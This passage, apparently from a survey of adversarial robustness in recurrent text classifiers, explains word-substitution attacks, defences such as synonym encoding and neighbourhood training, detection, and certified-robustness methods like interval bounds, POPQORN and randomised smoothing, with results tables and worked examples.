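| Ordinary spelling corrector | 79.3% | 55.8% | 37.0% | 71.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Recogniser, pass on | 79.3% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 70.3% | 51.6% | 39.8% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 80.1% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 70.7% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
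| Second recogniser | 78.8% | 59.6% | 49.0% | 70.1% | 53.6% | 47.2% |

The recogniser helps the character-level classifier most, but after two edits both classifiers' accuracy is near or below chance. Results vary with the type of edit. With the neutral word, the word-level classifier kept 79.9% accuracy after two swaps but only 61.2% after two insertions.

The second recogniser was the most accurate, reducing the share of wrongly recognised words from 10.2% to 6.9%, yet it protected the classifiers less well than the neutral word did. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of choices a defence leaves to the attacker. They define a recogniser's sensitivity as the number of different inputs that reach the classifier, divided by the number of misspellings tried. If 100 misspellings of a word lead to three different outputs, the sensitivity is 3%. For classifiers that read characters,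 sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A recogniser that guesses at rare words is right more often, but each wrong guess is another input that might fool the classifier. This may also be why the ordinary corrector made the word-level classifier slightly worse under attack, since without it most misspellings become the unknown token.

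The attack appears to have treated the recogniser and the classifier as one system and tried every permitted edit for the first change. That makes it a much harder test than the one Gao and colleagues used for their corrector. The rules still favoured the defence, because the attacker could not change a word's first and last letters, which the recogniser relies on. DeepWordBug has no such restriction. Pruthi and colleagues also checked that people could still understand the altered reviews. In a sample of 50 that had fooled the classifier, 48 kept their original sentiment.

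### One code for each group of synonyms

Neither a spelling corrector nor a word recogniser has any reason to change "horrific" back to "terrible". The Synonym Encoding Method of Wang and colleagues instead gives both words the same code, so that the LSTM cannot tell which one the writer used. It builds the codes before training:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word, and take the words in that order, skipping any that already have a code.
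2. Find up to ten of the word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, in embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one. Otherwise, let the word be its own code.
4. Give the same code to all of its neighbours that do not have one yet.

The program then replaces every word with its code, both in training and in use, and the model needs no other change.

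A group can include words with different meanings, because two words that are both close to a third may not be close to each other. Suppose that "movie" is close to "film", "film" to "picture", and "picture" to "photo". If "movie" is encoded first, "film" gets the same code, followed by "picture" and then "photo", so the model reads "photo" as "movie". When Wang and colleagues allowed larger distances between synonyms, accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then fell. Protection was much weaker when they encoded the words in random order instead of by frequency.

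On IMDB reviews, the encoding lowered an LSTM's ordinary accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.8%. It raised accuracy under PWWS from 2.2% to 77.3%, and under the genetic attack from 2.6% to 77.0%. A bidirectional LSTM gained about as much. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, protection varied more between the attacks. An LSTM had 69.0% accuracy on unaltered questions, and its accuracy was 66.2% under the genetic attack but only 54.9% under PWWS.

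An attack can still succeed when synonyms share a code, because a synonym can lie just outside a word's group, and replacing the word with it changes the code. A developer could remove this gap by merging all words that any chain of synonyms connects. When Dong and colleagues tried this on IMDB, accuracy was 71.3% both with and without an attack, because the merging also removed distinctions that the model needed.

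*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) calls fixed codes too restrictive when an altered text is far from anything in the training set. It instead proposes replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms before they reach the embedding layer, so the model sees many versions of each text.

### Training over the region between synonyms

Random synonyms rarely include the combination that a determined attacker would find. According to Dong and colleagues, the average IMDB review has 6^108 possible combinations of replacements, as many as six options for each of 108 words. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, therefore train on mixtures of synonyms. If a word and its synonyms have the embeddings v_1 … v_m, a mixture is:

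```
v = β_1 v_1 + … + β_m v_m,   with every β_j ≥ 0 and β_1 + … + β_m = 1
```

For "terrible", "horrific" and "awful", the weights might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. All such mixtures form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. This region serves the same purpose as the ball of radius ε in Miyato and colleagues' method, but it extends only towards words an attacker might use. Because the region is continuous, a program can follow gradients through it.

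Zhou and colleagues draw the mixture weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls whether a mixture stays close to a single word or blends many. They then adjust the weights in small steps that increase the model's error, and train the model on all the mixtures along the way. To classify a new text, the model processes 16 random mixtures of it and averages the predictions, counting confident ones more heavily.

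The training region also has to include synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker replaces "terrible" with "horrific", the model will mix "horrific" with its synonyms, some of which are not synonyms of "terrible". When Zhou and colleagues left out these more distant words during training, accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack fell from 75.4% to 30.4%. Removing the search for harmful mixtures lowered accuracy by almost 35 points, and using a single mixture at test time lowered it by about nine. Their comparison method, which replaced whole words with random synonyms and averaged the answers, gave an LSTM 37.7% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 82.3% for the full method.

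The method of Dong and colleagues also searches the convex hull, but without random draws. Since many mixtures are far from any real word, it subtracts a penalty from the quantity that the search tries to maximise:

```
H(w) = −Σ w_j log w_j
```

H is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all words have equal weight, so penalising it steers the search toward points near an actual synonym. The penalty raised their CNN's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

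The table compares the defences on LSTMs trained on IMDB reviews. In each case, the genetic attack includes its language-model check:

| Study and model | No attack | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, no defence | 87.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, synonym codes | 86.8% | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, no defence | 89.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, random mixtures | 88.2% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
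| Dong and colleagues, no defence | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Dong and colleagues, mixtures by gradient | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The LSTMs differ in design, and Wang and colleagues attacked only 200 reviews while the others attacked 1,000, so gaps of a few points between studies mean little. All three studies show a much larger gap between defended and undefended models. Without the language-model constraint, the genetic attack reduced accuracy a little further, to 77.2% for Zhou and colleagues and 76.7% for Dong and colleagues. On the shorter news items, the method of Zhou and colleagues kept an LSTM's accuracy at 89.5% under this stronger attack, compared with 9.8% without a defence.

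Dong and colleagues also took the embeddings from a model trained with their defence, froze them and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 84.1% on unaltered reviews and 73.4% under the genetic attack. The same kind of LSTM with standard GloVe embeddings reached 88.5% and 7.9%. Most of the protection therefore came from the embeddings rather than the LSTM.

These tests are better than checking a defence on old altered texts, because the attacks used the defended model's scores to search for replacements. But the attacks and defences drew their synonyms from the same kind of source. Wang and colleagues built every synonym set from the same adjusted embeddings, while Zhou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues took theirs from the genetic attack itself. An attacker with a larger set of synonyms, such as TextFooler's, could use words that are outside the region the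 model trained on or that have a different code.

The random mixtures also cast doubt on the measured robustness, because they make the model's scores vary slightly from one query to the next. This variation can mislead an attack that compares scores to decide whether an edit helped. An attacker who knew this could send each text several times and average the results, but the published versions of the genetic attack and PWWS do not. Training with provable bounds avoids such doubts for a stated set of replacements, but usually reduces accuracy on unaltered text more.

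### A defence designed for recurrent networks

None of these methods depends on recurrence, and their developers tested most of them on other kinds of network too. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) deals with recurrent classifiers specifically, but not with text. Its classifiers detect malicious programs from the sequence of calls a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The paper argues that recurrent networks suit this task because the hidden state carries context across a long sequence, whereas a CNN uses context only from neighbouring calls.

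The study adapts four of its defences from work on CNNs. One idea is to combine several models so that a change in one part of the sequence cannot fool them all. The study reports that its methods cut the number of altered programs escaping detection by more than 85%, and argues that this is valuable in security even though some still get through. The figure does not apply to text, because a sequence of calls has no spelling to correct and no synonyms to merge. The study also does not establish how well the defences would work against an attacker who spread changes across the whole sequence to defeat the combined models.

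### Detecting altered text

A service might also refuse a suspicious text, or pass it to a person, instead of trying to classify it correctly. Earlier detectors looked for unusually rare words or irregular output scores. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, test how much a text depends on single words. They start from the idea that an altered text usually lies close to the boundary between two labels, where small changes have large effects. Their method has three steps:

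1. Rank the words by the size of the gradient, and take the top 20.
2. Mask each of these words in turn, and measure how far the model's vector for the whole text moves.
3. Give a bidirectional LSTM the two numbers for each word, in the order of the text, and let it decide whether someone has altered the text.

The movement in step 2 is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors with and without the mask. It averaged 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. Choosing the words at random produced almost the same ratio, so altered texts seem less stable overall, not only at the words the attacker changed. Gradient ranking still improved detection. On news items, the detector scored 0.84 to 0.90 with it and 0.72 to 0.80 with random words. Tuck and Verma report accuracy above 85% across three datasets and three attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. TextShield, an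 older detector that uses four LSTMs to read gradient-based features, did about as well on news items.

In these experiments the recurrent network is part of the defence, and the models under attack are two transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. CLASP is a detector for state space models, which are a type of recurrent language model. An LSTM classifier could in principle use Tuck and Verma's method, with the unknown token as the mask, but the results might differ because masking an early word would change every later hidden state. A word's position could therefore affect the measurement as much as tampering does.

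An accuracy of 85% is also less useful in practice than in a test set where half the texts are altered. Suppose one message in 100 is altered, and the detector is right 85% of the time on both altered and unaltered messages. Of 10,000 messages, it would flag 85 of the 100 altered ones and 1,485 of the 9,900 others, so only about one flagged message in 18 would be an attack. False alarms matter less if flagged messages are only sent for a second check.

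The three attacks in these experiments search only for a change of label. An attacker who knew about the detector could add its output to the search and keep only replacements that fool the classifier without making the text unusually sensitive to masking.

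## 2019 onwards: proving that no allowed change alters the answer

When an attack fails on a text, a better search might still succeed. Trying every altered version would show whether any attack can work, but this is possible only for very short texts. A ten-word text with five options per word, counting the original, has 5^10 versions, or about 9.8 million. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight replacements for each word of an IMDB review. The median review then had 10^31 versions, and one had 10^271. A program that classified a million versions a second would need about 3 × 10^17 years for the median review.

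In 2019 researchers began to prove, for a given text, that no allowed change would alter a recurrent network's answer, without running the network on every changed version. Such a proof is called a certificate. Similar proofs already existed for image classifiers, but those methods could not handle the gates of an LSTM, which multiply one changing quantity by another.

### What a certificate proves

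A certificate needs an exact list of the changes it covers. Jia and colleagues define S(x, i) as the set of words allowed at position i of a text x, including the original word. The allowed texts are then all the combinations:

```
B(x) = { x' : x'_i is in S(x, i) for every position i }
```

A certificate for x proves that the model gives the same answer on every text in B(x). Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

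Jia and colleagues took their synonyms from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues but had to change its rules. That attack could replace a word and later replace the replacement, and it checked each new word against the text as altered so far. One edit could therefore allow or forbid another, which left no fixed set of allowed changes for a proof to cover. Jia and colleagues checked every replacement against the original text and allowed only one per position.

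Some methods compute a network's robustness exactly by solving a logic or optimisation problem. According to *RNN-Guard* (2023), these methods work only for small models whose activation functions consist of straight pieces, which rules out the curved σ and tanh of an LSTM. Certifiers for LSTMs instead compute a region that contains every output the allowed texts can produce, and perhaps some outputs that none of them can. If the whole region corresponds to the right answer, the proof is complete. Otherwise, either an attack exists or the region is too large, and the calculation does not show which. The true share of texts that withstand every allowed change therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

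### Passing boxes through the recurrence

The simplest way to find such a region is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. For each coordinate of the embedding at position i, the program takes the smallest and largest values among the words in S(x, i). Together, these intervals form a box around the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. The program then computes intervals for the hidden state at each step from the previous state's intervals and the next word's box, using these rules:

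```
sum:                 [l1, u1] + [l2, u2] = [l1 + l2, u1 + u2]
weight a ≥ 0:        a × [l, u] = [a l, a u]
weight a < 0:        a × [l, u] = [a u, a l]
tanh (likewise σ):   tanh [l, u] = [tanh l, tanh u]
product:             smallest and largest of l1 l2, l1 u2, u1 l2, u1 u2
```

Earlier work on images had supplied all of these rules except the one for products, which Jia and colleagues added for LSTM gates. They also added a rule for attention weights. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied interval bounds to text in the same year.

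Take the scalar network h_t = tanh(0.9 h_(t-1) + x_t) and the two words "terrible plot", with invented embeddings. Suppose that "terrible" has the value −1.0 and its synonyms "horrific" and "awful" have −0.8 and −1.1, so that the first box is [−1.1, −0.8]. "Plot" has the value 0.1 and "story" 0.2, so the second box is [0.1, 0.2]. From a starting state of 0, the calculation is:

```
first state:    [tanh(−1.1), tanh(−0.8)]                           = [−0.80, −0.66]
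second state:   [tanh(0.9 × −0.80 + 0.1), tanh(0.9 × −0.66 + 0.2)] = [−0.55, −0.38]
```

If the classifier labels a review negative whenever the last state is below 0, these two lines prove that all six versions are negative. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, not with the number of combinations. For a CNN trained to have tight bounds, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

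### How the bounds lose precision

The bounds in this example are exact because "awful plot" produces the lower bound and "horrific story" produces the upper one. Bounds usually become inexact in three places.

The first box can already be too large. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0) and its only synonym has (0, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a certificate has to hold at those points too, even though there may be no word at either.

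Products are worse, because the interval rule lets the two factors vary independently. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and an LSTM multiplies a gate with the value (x + 1)/2 by a content value of −x. The gate lies in [0, 1] and the content in [−1, 1], so the product rule gives [−1, 1]. But the gate equals 1 only when x is 1, and then the content is −1. The product, −x(x + 1)/2, peaks at 0.125 when x is −0.5. Its true range is [−1, 0.125], so almost half of the computed interval is impossible.

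The recurrence then feeds the enlarged interval into the next step. A state with two numbers, a and b, shows how quickly the excess can grow even without gates. At each step, let the network compute:

```
new a = 0.707 (a − b)
new b = 0.707 (a + b)
```

This update rotates the state by 45 degrees, so if a and b start anywhere in [−1, 1], they are back in [−1, 1] after two steps. Interval bounds give [−1.41, 1.41] after one step. These bounds are correct for each number separately, but they also allow a and b to both be 1.41, which is impossible. After two steps the bounds are [−2, 2], and after 20 steps they are [−1024, 1024], although the true range is still [−1, 1]. In a real network, tanh would keep the numbers between −1 and 1, but an interval that covers nearly all of that range is too wide to prove anything.

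### Training an LSTM for tight bounds

Bounds this loose are useless for most ordinary LSTMs, so Jia and colleagues trained their models to keep them tight. Their training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the worst error that the interval bounds permit:

```
(1 − κ) × error on the text  +  κ × upper bound on the error over B(x)
```

On IMDB, κ reached 0.8. Training began with boxes shrunk to a point and gradually enlarged them. Training the LSTM on full-sized boxes from the start lowered its certified accuracy on development data from 62.5% to 43.7%. The models also had an extra layer that transformed each word's embedding before the boxes were drawn, so that training could move synonyms to positions that a box fits closely. A CNN reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data with this layer and at most 52.2% without it.

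Their LSTM was bidirectional and averaged its states over all positions. The table gives results for 1,000 IMDB test reviews:

| Model | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | With random synonym replacements | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | With interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| CNN | With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
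| Average of word embeddings | With interval bounds | 70.5% | 68.9% |

No attack within the allowed set could reduce the accuracy of the LSTM trained with interval bounds below 63.0% on these reviews. The worst-case accuracy of the LSTM trained on random replacements could be anywhere between 0% and 33.0%. The mixture-based defences of Zhou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues kept LSTMs at around 80% accuracy under a genetic attack, but came with no proof that a stronger search would fail.

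The LSTM did worse than the CNN, and worse even than a model that ignores word order. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many successive steps in a recurrent network amplify the looseness of the bounds. The LSTM's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy differ by only 1.7 points, so it really is less robust than the CNN, and loose bounds at test time cannot explain the result. If looseness is the cause, it had its effect during training, when the LSTM had to give up more accuracy to keep its bounds tight.

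The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89% to 81% accuracy, and it classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. One pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

A recurrent network can remember an early word and still be certified robust, at least over short sequences. Certifiable training could encourage forgetting, because a state that ignores its inputs has perfectly tight bounds. Jia and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of three to ten words, where an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so it had learned to carry the first word through as many as eight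 updates that the attacker controlled. It needed 300 hidden units and 50 passes of ordinary training before certifiable training. A film review involves far more updates, about 200.

### Replacing intervals with planes

Intervals lose precision because they discard the relationship between quantities that depend on the same input. In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) kept part of that relationship by bounding each product with planes. To their knowledge, this was the first method to give recurrent networks a guarantee of this kind.

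The earlier product shows why planes help. Let a be the gate, between 0 and 1, and b the content, between −1 and 1. Two upper bounds hold for every such pair:

```
ab ≤ a
ab ≤ 1 − a + b
```

With a = (x + 1)/2 and b = −x, the first bound becomes 0.5 + 0.5x, which can be as high as 1, and the second becomes 0.5 − 1.5x, which can be as high as 2. Neither improves on the interval rule. But three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second equals 0.5 for every x, so the product can never exceed 0.5. The true maximum is 0.125, so the combined plane removes more than half of the interval rule's excess.

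An LSTM contains two products of this type, σ(v)z and σ(v)tanh(z). Plotted against v and z, each is a curved surface, and POPQORN uses gradient descent to find one plane just above it and another just below. It then works backwards from the output, replacing the products with these planes, until it has bounds on the class scores that depend linearly on the input embeddings. For a given distance ε by which an attacker may move each input, it checks whether the lower bound for the right class exceeds the upper bounds for the others. A binary search finds the largest ε that passes.

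Ko and colleagues compared this certified distance with the smallest successful change that an attack could find. They used handwritten digits, which an LSTM with 32 hidden units read in slices. The distances in the table are averages, measured as the largest change to any pixel:

| Steps in the sequence | Certified distance | Distance at which the attack succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 13 |
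| 7 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.315 | 32 |

The smallest change that fools the model lies between the certified distance and the distance found by the attack, and the gap between them widens as sequences get longer. Some of the gap may come from the attack missing smaller changes, but the certified distance also halves as sequences grow from 4 to 14 steps. Certifying 1,000 images on a server with 16 graphics processors took about four hours for the 4-step LSTMs and a day for the 14-step ones.

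For text, Ko and colleagues studied an LSTM that sorted questions by the type of answer required. For each word separately, they calculated a certified distance within which changing its embedding could not alter the classification. In a question about a location, "mountain" had one of the three smallest distances, which fits its importance to the classification. But if no other word's embedding lies within that distance of "mountain", the certificate covers no actual substitution.

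### Prover and Cert-RNN

POPQORN picks one plane above and one below each surface, and it runs a slow search for every gate product. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, presented a faster program, Prover, that also chooses planes with the final answer in mind. To bound a product from below, it proceeds as follows:

1. Sample 100 points on the surface.
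2. Find the plane that stays below all of these points with the least total distance to them. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
3. Calculate exactly how far the surface dips below the plane between the sampled points, and lower the plane by that amount.
4. Repeat the sampling in four triangular parts of the region to get four more planes, each of which is still valid over the whole region.
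5. Mix the five planes, adjusting their weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the right class's lead over a wrong one.

The last step mixes planes, because the plane closest to the surface is not always the most useful. Ryou and colleagues give an example with a single LSTM cell, in which the right score must exceed the wrong one for every allowed input. With the closest planes, the proven lead was only −0.11, so the proof failed. Mixing planes raised it to 0.01, which is enough.

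They compared Prover with POPQORN on ten digit images, each read by an LSTM in seven slices. For changes to the first slice, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 348 seconds with mixed planes and 65 without them, and both versions certified larger changes than POPQORN. Mixing planes helped most with larger perturbations and deeper networks. In one test on a two-layer LSTM, it raised the share of certified images from 39% to 89%.

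Prover also certified classifiers for spoken words and for motion-sensor data. The motion-sensor classifier had four LSTM layers of 256 units each. Ryou and colleagues did not test Prover on text. Sequence length remained the main obstacle because imprecision still accumulates at each step. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.01, Prover certified 91% of images for an LSTM that read four slices and 63% for one that read seven.

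Both studies found smaller certified distances for early inputs than for late ones, but they explain this differently. Ko and colleagues saw it in an LSTM that read a digit as a series of pen movements, and they point out that moving an early point shifts everything drawn after it. Ryou and colleagues saw it with image slices and attribute it to the bounds, since error from the first slice passes through all the later steps. A small certified distance may therefore reflect a sensitive model or loose bounds, so an attacker could not rely on it to decide where to edit. Early inputs can even be the least influential in a network that uses its last state, because of fading gradients.

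*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used a different shape, the zonotope, which describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the product example, the gate is 0.5 + 0.5e and the content is −e, with the same unknown e in both. Multiplying them gives −0.5e − 0.5e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the product is at most 0.5, the same bound as the mixed planes gave. The program finally checks whether every point in the output zonotope gives the right answer, as described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022). *RNN-Guard* reports that Cert-RNN was more precise and more efficient than POPQORN, and offers its own certificates against attackers who change several inputs of a sequence at once.

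### Insertions and deletions

None of these methods covers inserted or deleted words, because each assigns a fixed box or ball to every position. If an attacker inserts a word at the beginning, every original word shifts one position to the right. The box at each position would have to contain both the word that was there and the one before it, which are usually unrelated.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) solved this problem for LSTMs with a method called ARC. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), by the same team, had introduced a small language in which a user lists the allowed insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. That paper's training method searched for harmful examples of some changes and used bounds for the rest. ARC certifies a model against changes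 specified in such a language. It uses the LSTM's recursive structure to pass compact descriptions of many inputs through the network one step at a time.

A simplified version for deleting and duplicating words shows why recurrence helps. Let S(i, k) be a box that contains every state the network can have after it has dealt with the first i words of the original text and the attacker has used exactly k edits. Let step(S, x) be the box that results when the network reads the word x from any state in S. Then S(i, k) is the smallest box around these three:

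```
step(S(i−1, k), x_i)                   word i stays
S(i−1, k−1)                            the attacker deletes word i
step(step(S(i−1, k−1), x_i), x_i)      the attacker duplicates word i
```

One box can contain altered texts of different lengths, because a forward-reading LSTM has no record of position apart from its state. Once the program has a box around the possible states, it can continue with the next original word without knowing which edits led there. For a 71-word text and up to three edits, the program needs 288 boxes, whereas there are almost 60,000 ways to delete up to three words and many more with duplications. The text is certified if all four final boxes, for zero to three edits, give the right answer. This shortcut doesn't work for a transformer, which has no single state that summarises the beginning of the text.

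A box that covers several kinds of edit is larger, so a model still needs training that keeps the bounds tight. Zhang and colleagues report that their training made models more robust to combinations of changes than existing techniques did, and that they could certify a high share of these models' answers.

### Certificates from random copies

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. It uses only the model's predictions and computes no bounds inside the network, so it works the same way for an LSTM, a transformer or a service whose design is secret. RanMASK, one such method for text, hides most of the words in each copy.

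The proof depends on how often the votes can notice a change. Suppose that a review has 100 words, that each copy shows ten of them at random, and that an attacker replaces any three. The chance that all three are hidden is:

```
(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73
```

The attacker's words are therefore hidden in 73% of copies, and the votes from those copies stay the same. At most 27% of the votes can change, so if more than 77% of all possible copies were originally classified as positive, a majority still will be. The certificate covers any three replacement words, including misspellings and opposites, and doesn't require a list of synonyms.

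There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the program estimates the share from a sample. If the model classifies 850 of 1,000 copies as positive, a standard statistical bound puts the true share above 79% with 99.9% confidence. The certificate holds with that confidence, whereas interval bounds give certainty. The model also has to classify each review 1,000 times, using only a tenth of the words each time.

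SAFER replaces words with randomly chosen related words instead of hiding them. Its copies remain readable, but the proof requires that a word and its replacement lead to similar sets of copies. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) argues that this requirement links many words with unrelated meanings, and reports that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. Jia and colleagues had found that when they connected every word to its synonyms, and those to their own synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary formed a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

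The causal intervention study also tried interval bounds on BERT but could certify nothing, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Longer sequences also loosen the bounds for an LSTM. Smoothing avoids this problem and can also handle changes in length. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes parts of a sequence at random and certifies the classifier's answer against all changes within a given edit distance, including insertions and deletions.

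### Changes outside the allowed set

A certificate against synonym swaps gives no protection against other kinds of changes. An attacker could still misspell a word in one of Jia and colleagues' certified reviews, or add a phrase such as "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of the review. Even a synonym from TextFooler's longer list may fall outside the set that the certificate covers.

The choice of allowed changes can also raise a model's certified accuracy for the wrong reasons. Words missing from Jia and colleagues' synonym vocabulary had no allowed replacements, so a model could have benefited from relying on them. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted these words from the reviews before classification.

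The set of allowed changes includes some that a reader might reject. In the paper's examples of successful attacks on an ordinary CNN, "incredible" became "unthinkable", and the "really bad" Christmas list on which a reviewer put a film became the "really wicked" one. In another review, "I can't wait till" the DVD comes out became "I couldn't wait unless". Certified training requires the model to give the same answer to all such versions, which may partly explain why it loses accuracy on ordinary text.

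Certified accuracy is also measured on unaltered test reviews, whereas a service under attack receives altered text. The service could compute a certificate for the altered text, but that certificate might not cover the original, because a word swap allowed in one direction may not be allowed in the other. For example, "horrific" may be among the eight nearest neighbours of "terrible" without the reverse being true.

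## Whether the recurrence itself is the cause

When Jia and colleagues trained several models for certified robustness, their LSTM did worse than a CNN and worse than a plain average of word embeddings. That suggests that recurrence is a weakness. But TextFooler also defeated BERT, which has no recurrence, so recurrence cannot be the only cause. Three explanations compete:

- **The state.** The network carries a small change forward in its hidden state, where it can grow or affect how the network processes later words.
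- **What the network learned.** The training data left the network with a rule that only resembles the right one, and another architecture might have learned the same wrong rule.
- **The word representation.** The tokens or embeddings already misrepresent the altered text before the recurrent layer receives it.

### Steering the hidden state

In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin treat the network as a dynamical system, whose state moves as inputs arrive. The attacker's perturbation is a control signal that steers the state away from the region where the network gives the right answer. The attacker first chooses a function V of the state that is low where the network is confident in the right class. At each step, the attack adds this perturbation to the input:

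```
d = α sign( (∂f/∂x)ᵀ ∇V(h) )
```

Here f is the state update, h is the current state, which earlier perturbations have already moved, and α limits the size of the change. The formula moves each input coordinate in the direction that raises V. It needs only the current state and input, whereas the attack of Papernot and colleagues needs the whole text first. An attacker could therefore, in principle, alter live speech before the sentence ends.

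Deka and colleagues also prove that such a perturbation exists if differences between states tend to grow even without further interference. The perturbation then makes e, the difference between the perturbed state and the original one, grow continuously. For the scalar network h_t = tanh(w h_(t-1) + x_t), the condition is that w times the slope of tanh must exceed 1. With w = 0.9 it never does, because the slope is at most 1. With w = 1.5, the product is about 1.5 near a state of 0 but only 0.39 once the state has settled at 0.86. No tanh network can meet the condition at every state between −1 and 1, because differences between states cannot keep growing within that range.

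A further theorem, for perturbations that the attacker computes as inputs arrive, adds a second condition: whatever e is, a small input change must be able to enlarge it. This generally fails when the state has more coordinates than the input, as it did in all four networks they tested. Two of these were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM:

| Task | Network | State and input coordinates | Accuracy before | Result of the attack |
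|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, by period | GRU | 2 and 1 | 97% | Fooled on examples from both classes |
| Handwritten digits, read row by row | Basic RNN | 56 and 28 | 96% | 29.8% accuracy with pixel changes of 0.1 |
| Human activity, from motion sensors | GRU | 50 and 9 | 93.4% | Success rate of 85–100% for five activities, 21% for lying down |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 128 and 50 | 82.7% | Two example reviews |

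The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a network that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. They also concern the distance between states, and a large distance does not always change the label.

For film reviews, the attack computes a perturbed embedding, then looks for a real word in roughly that direction among 20 that the language model GPT-2 ranks as plausible after the previous four words. In one of the two examples, "this film is really bad" became "this film is really fantastic", which could also change a human reader's judgment of the review. Deka and colleagues report no success rate on text. Their results on digits do not show that recurrence is the cause either, since the fast gradient sign method had already fooled an image network on most digits. The control account explains how an attacker can use the state, but not whether a network without a state would be safer.

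*Improving adversarial attacks on recurrent neural networks by exploiting temporal dependence*, a 2023 doctoral thesis from the South Korean university KAIST, also bases an attack on hidden-state transitions. It studies online tasks, in which the network must answer while the sequence is still arriving. It argues that attacks designed for other networks cannot fully assess robustness on these tasks. Its data are time series, including medical records, rather than text.

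### Rules that the network only seems to have learned

To find out what a trained network has learned, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, converted recurrent networks into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves from one to another as it reads each character, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check whether a string has an even number of 1s. A recurrent network trained to accept or reject strings works in a similar way, but its state is a vector of real numbers. The extraction has four steps:

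1. A learning algorithm asks the network to classify chosen strings, and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The program compares this automaton with a simplified map of the network, which groups nearby state vectors together.
3. Where the two disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it. If the automaton was wrong, the string goes back to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. If the map was wrong, the program splits one of its groups in two.
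4. The process repeats until the automaton and the map agree, or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a string that the network and the proposed automaton classify differently. A researcher who knows the correct rule can check whether the network misclassified it.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But it also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", though none contains an @ sign. Their method found each string in under four seconds, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A GRU that classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly also wrongly accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses.

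Weiss and colleagues conclude that the parentheses network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. The email data may have had a similar gap. They made the invalid addresses by altering valid ones in up to nine places, so the training data may have included few short strings with no @ sign.

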